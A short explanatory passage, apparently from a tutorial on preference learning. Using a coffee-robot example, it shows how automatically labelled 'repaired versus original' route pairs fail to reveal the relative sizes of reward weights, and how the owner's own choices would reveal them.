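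Automatic labels also discard information about trade-offs. In the coffee robot example, suppose an editor repairs the one fault in each of routes A, B and C, so that every repaired route is quick, stays clear of the person and keeps the cup upright. The editor then labels each repaired route the winner over its original. From these perfect minimal pairs, the robot learns that all three weights are positive but nothing about their sizes, because the repaired route always wins. If each pair appeared equally often, a typical fitting program would give the three weights the same value and rate A, B and C equally. If the editor had repaired slow routes more often than the others, speed would get the largest weight, and the robot would choose B or C over A. The weights would depend on how often the editor made each repair, not on what the owner wants.

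The same pairs would be informative if the owner answered the questions. The owner would pick the repaired route more often for repairs they cared about more, and the robot could work out all three weights from those rates.
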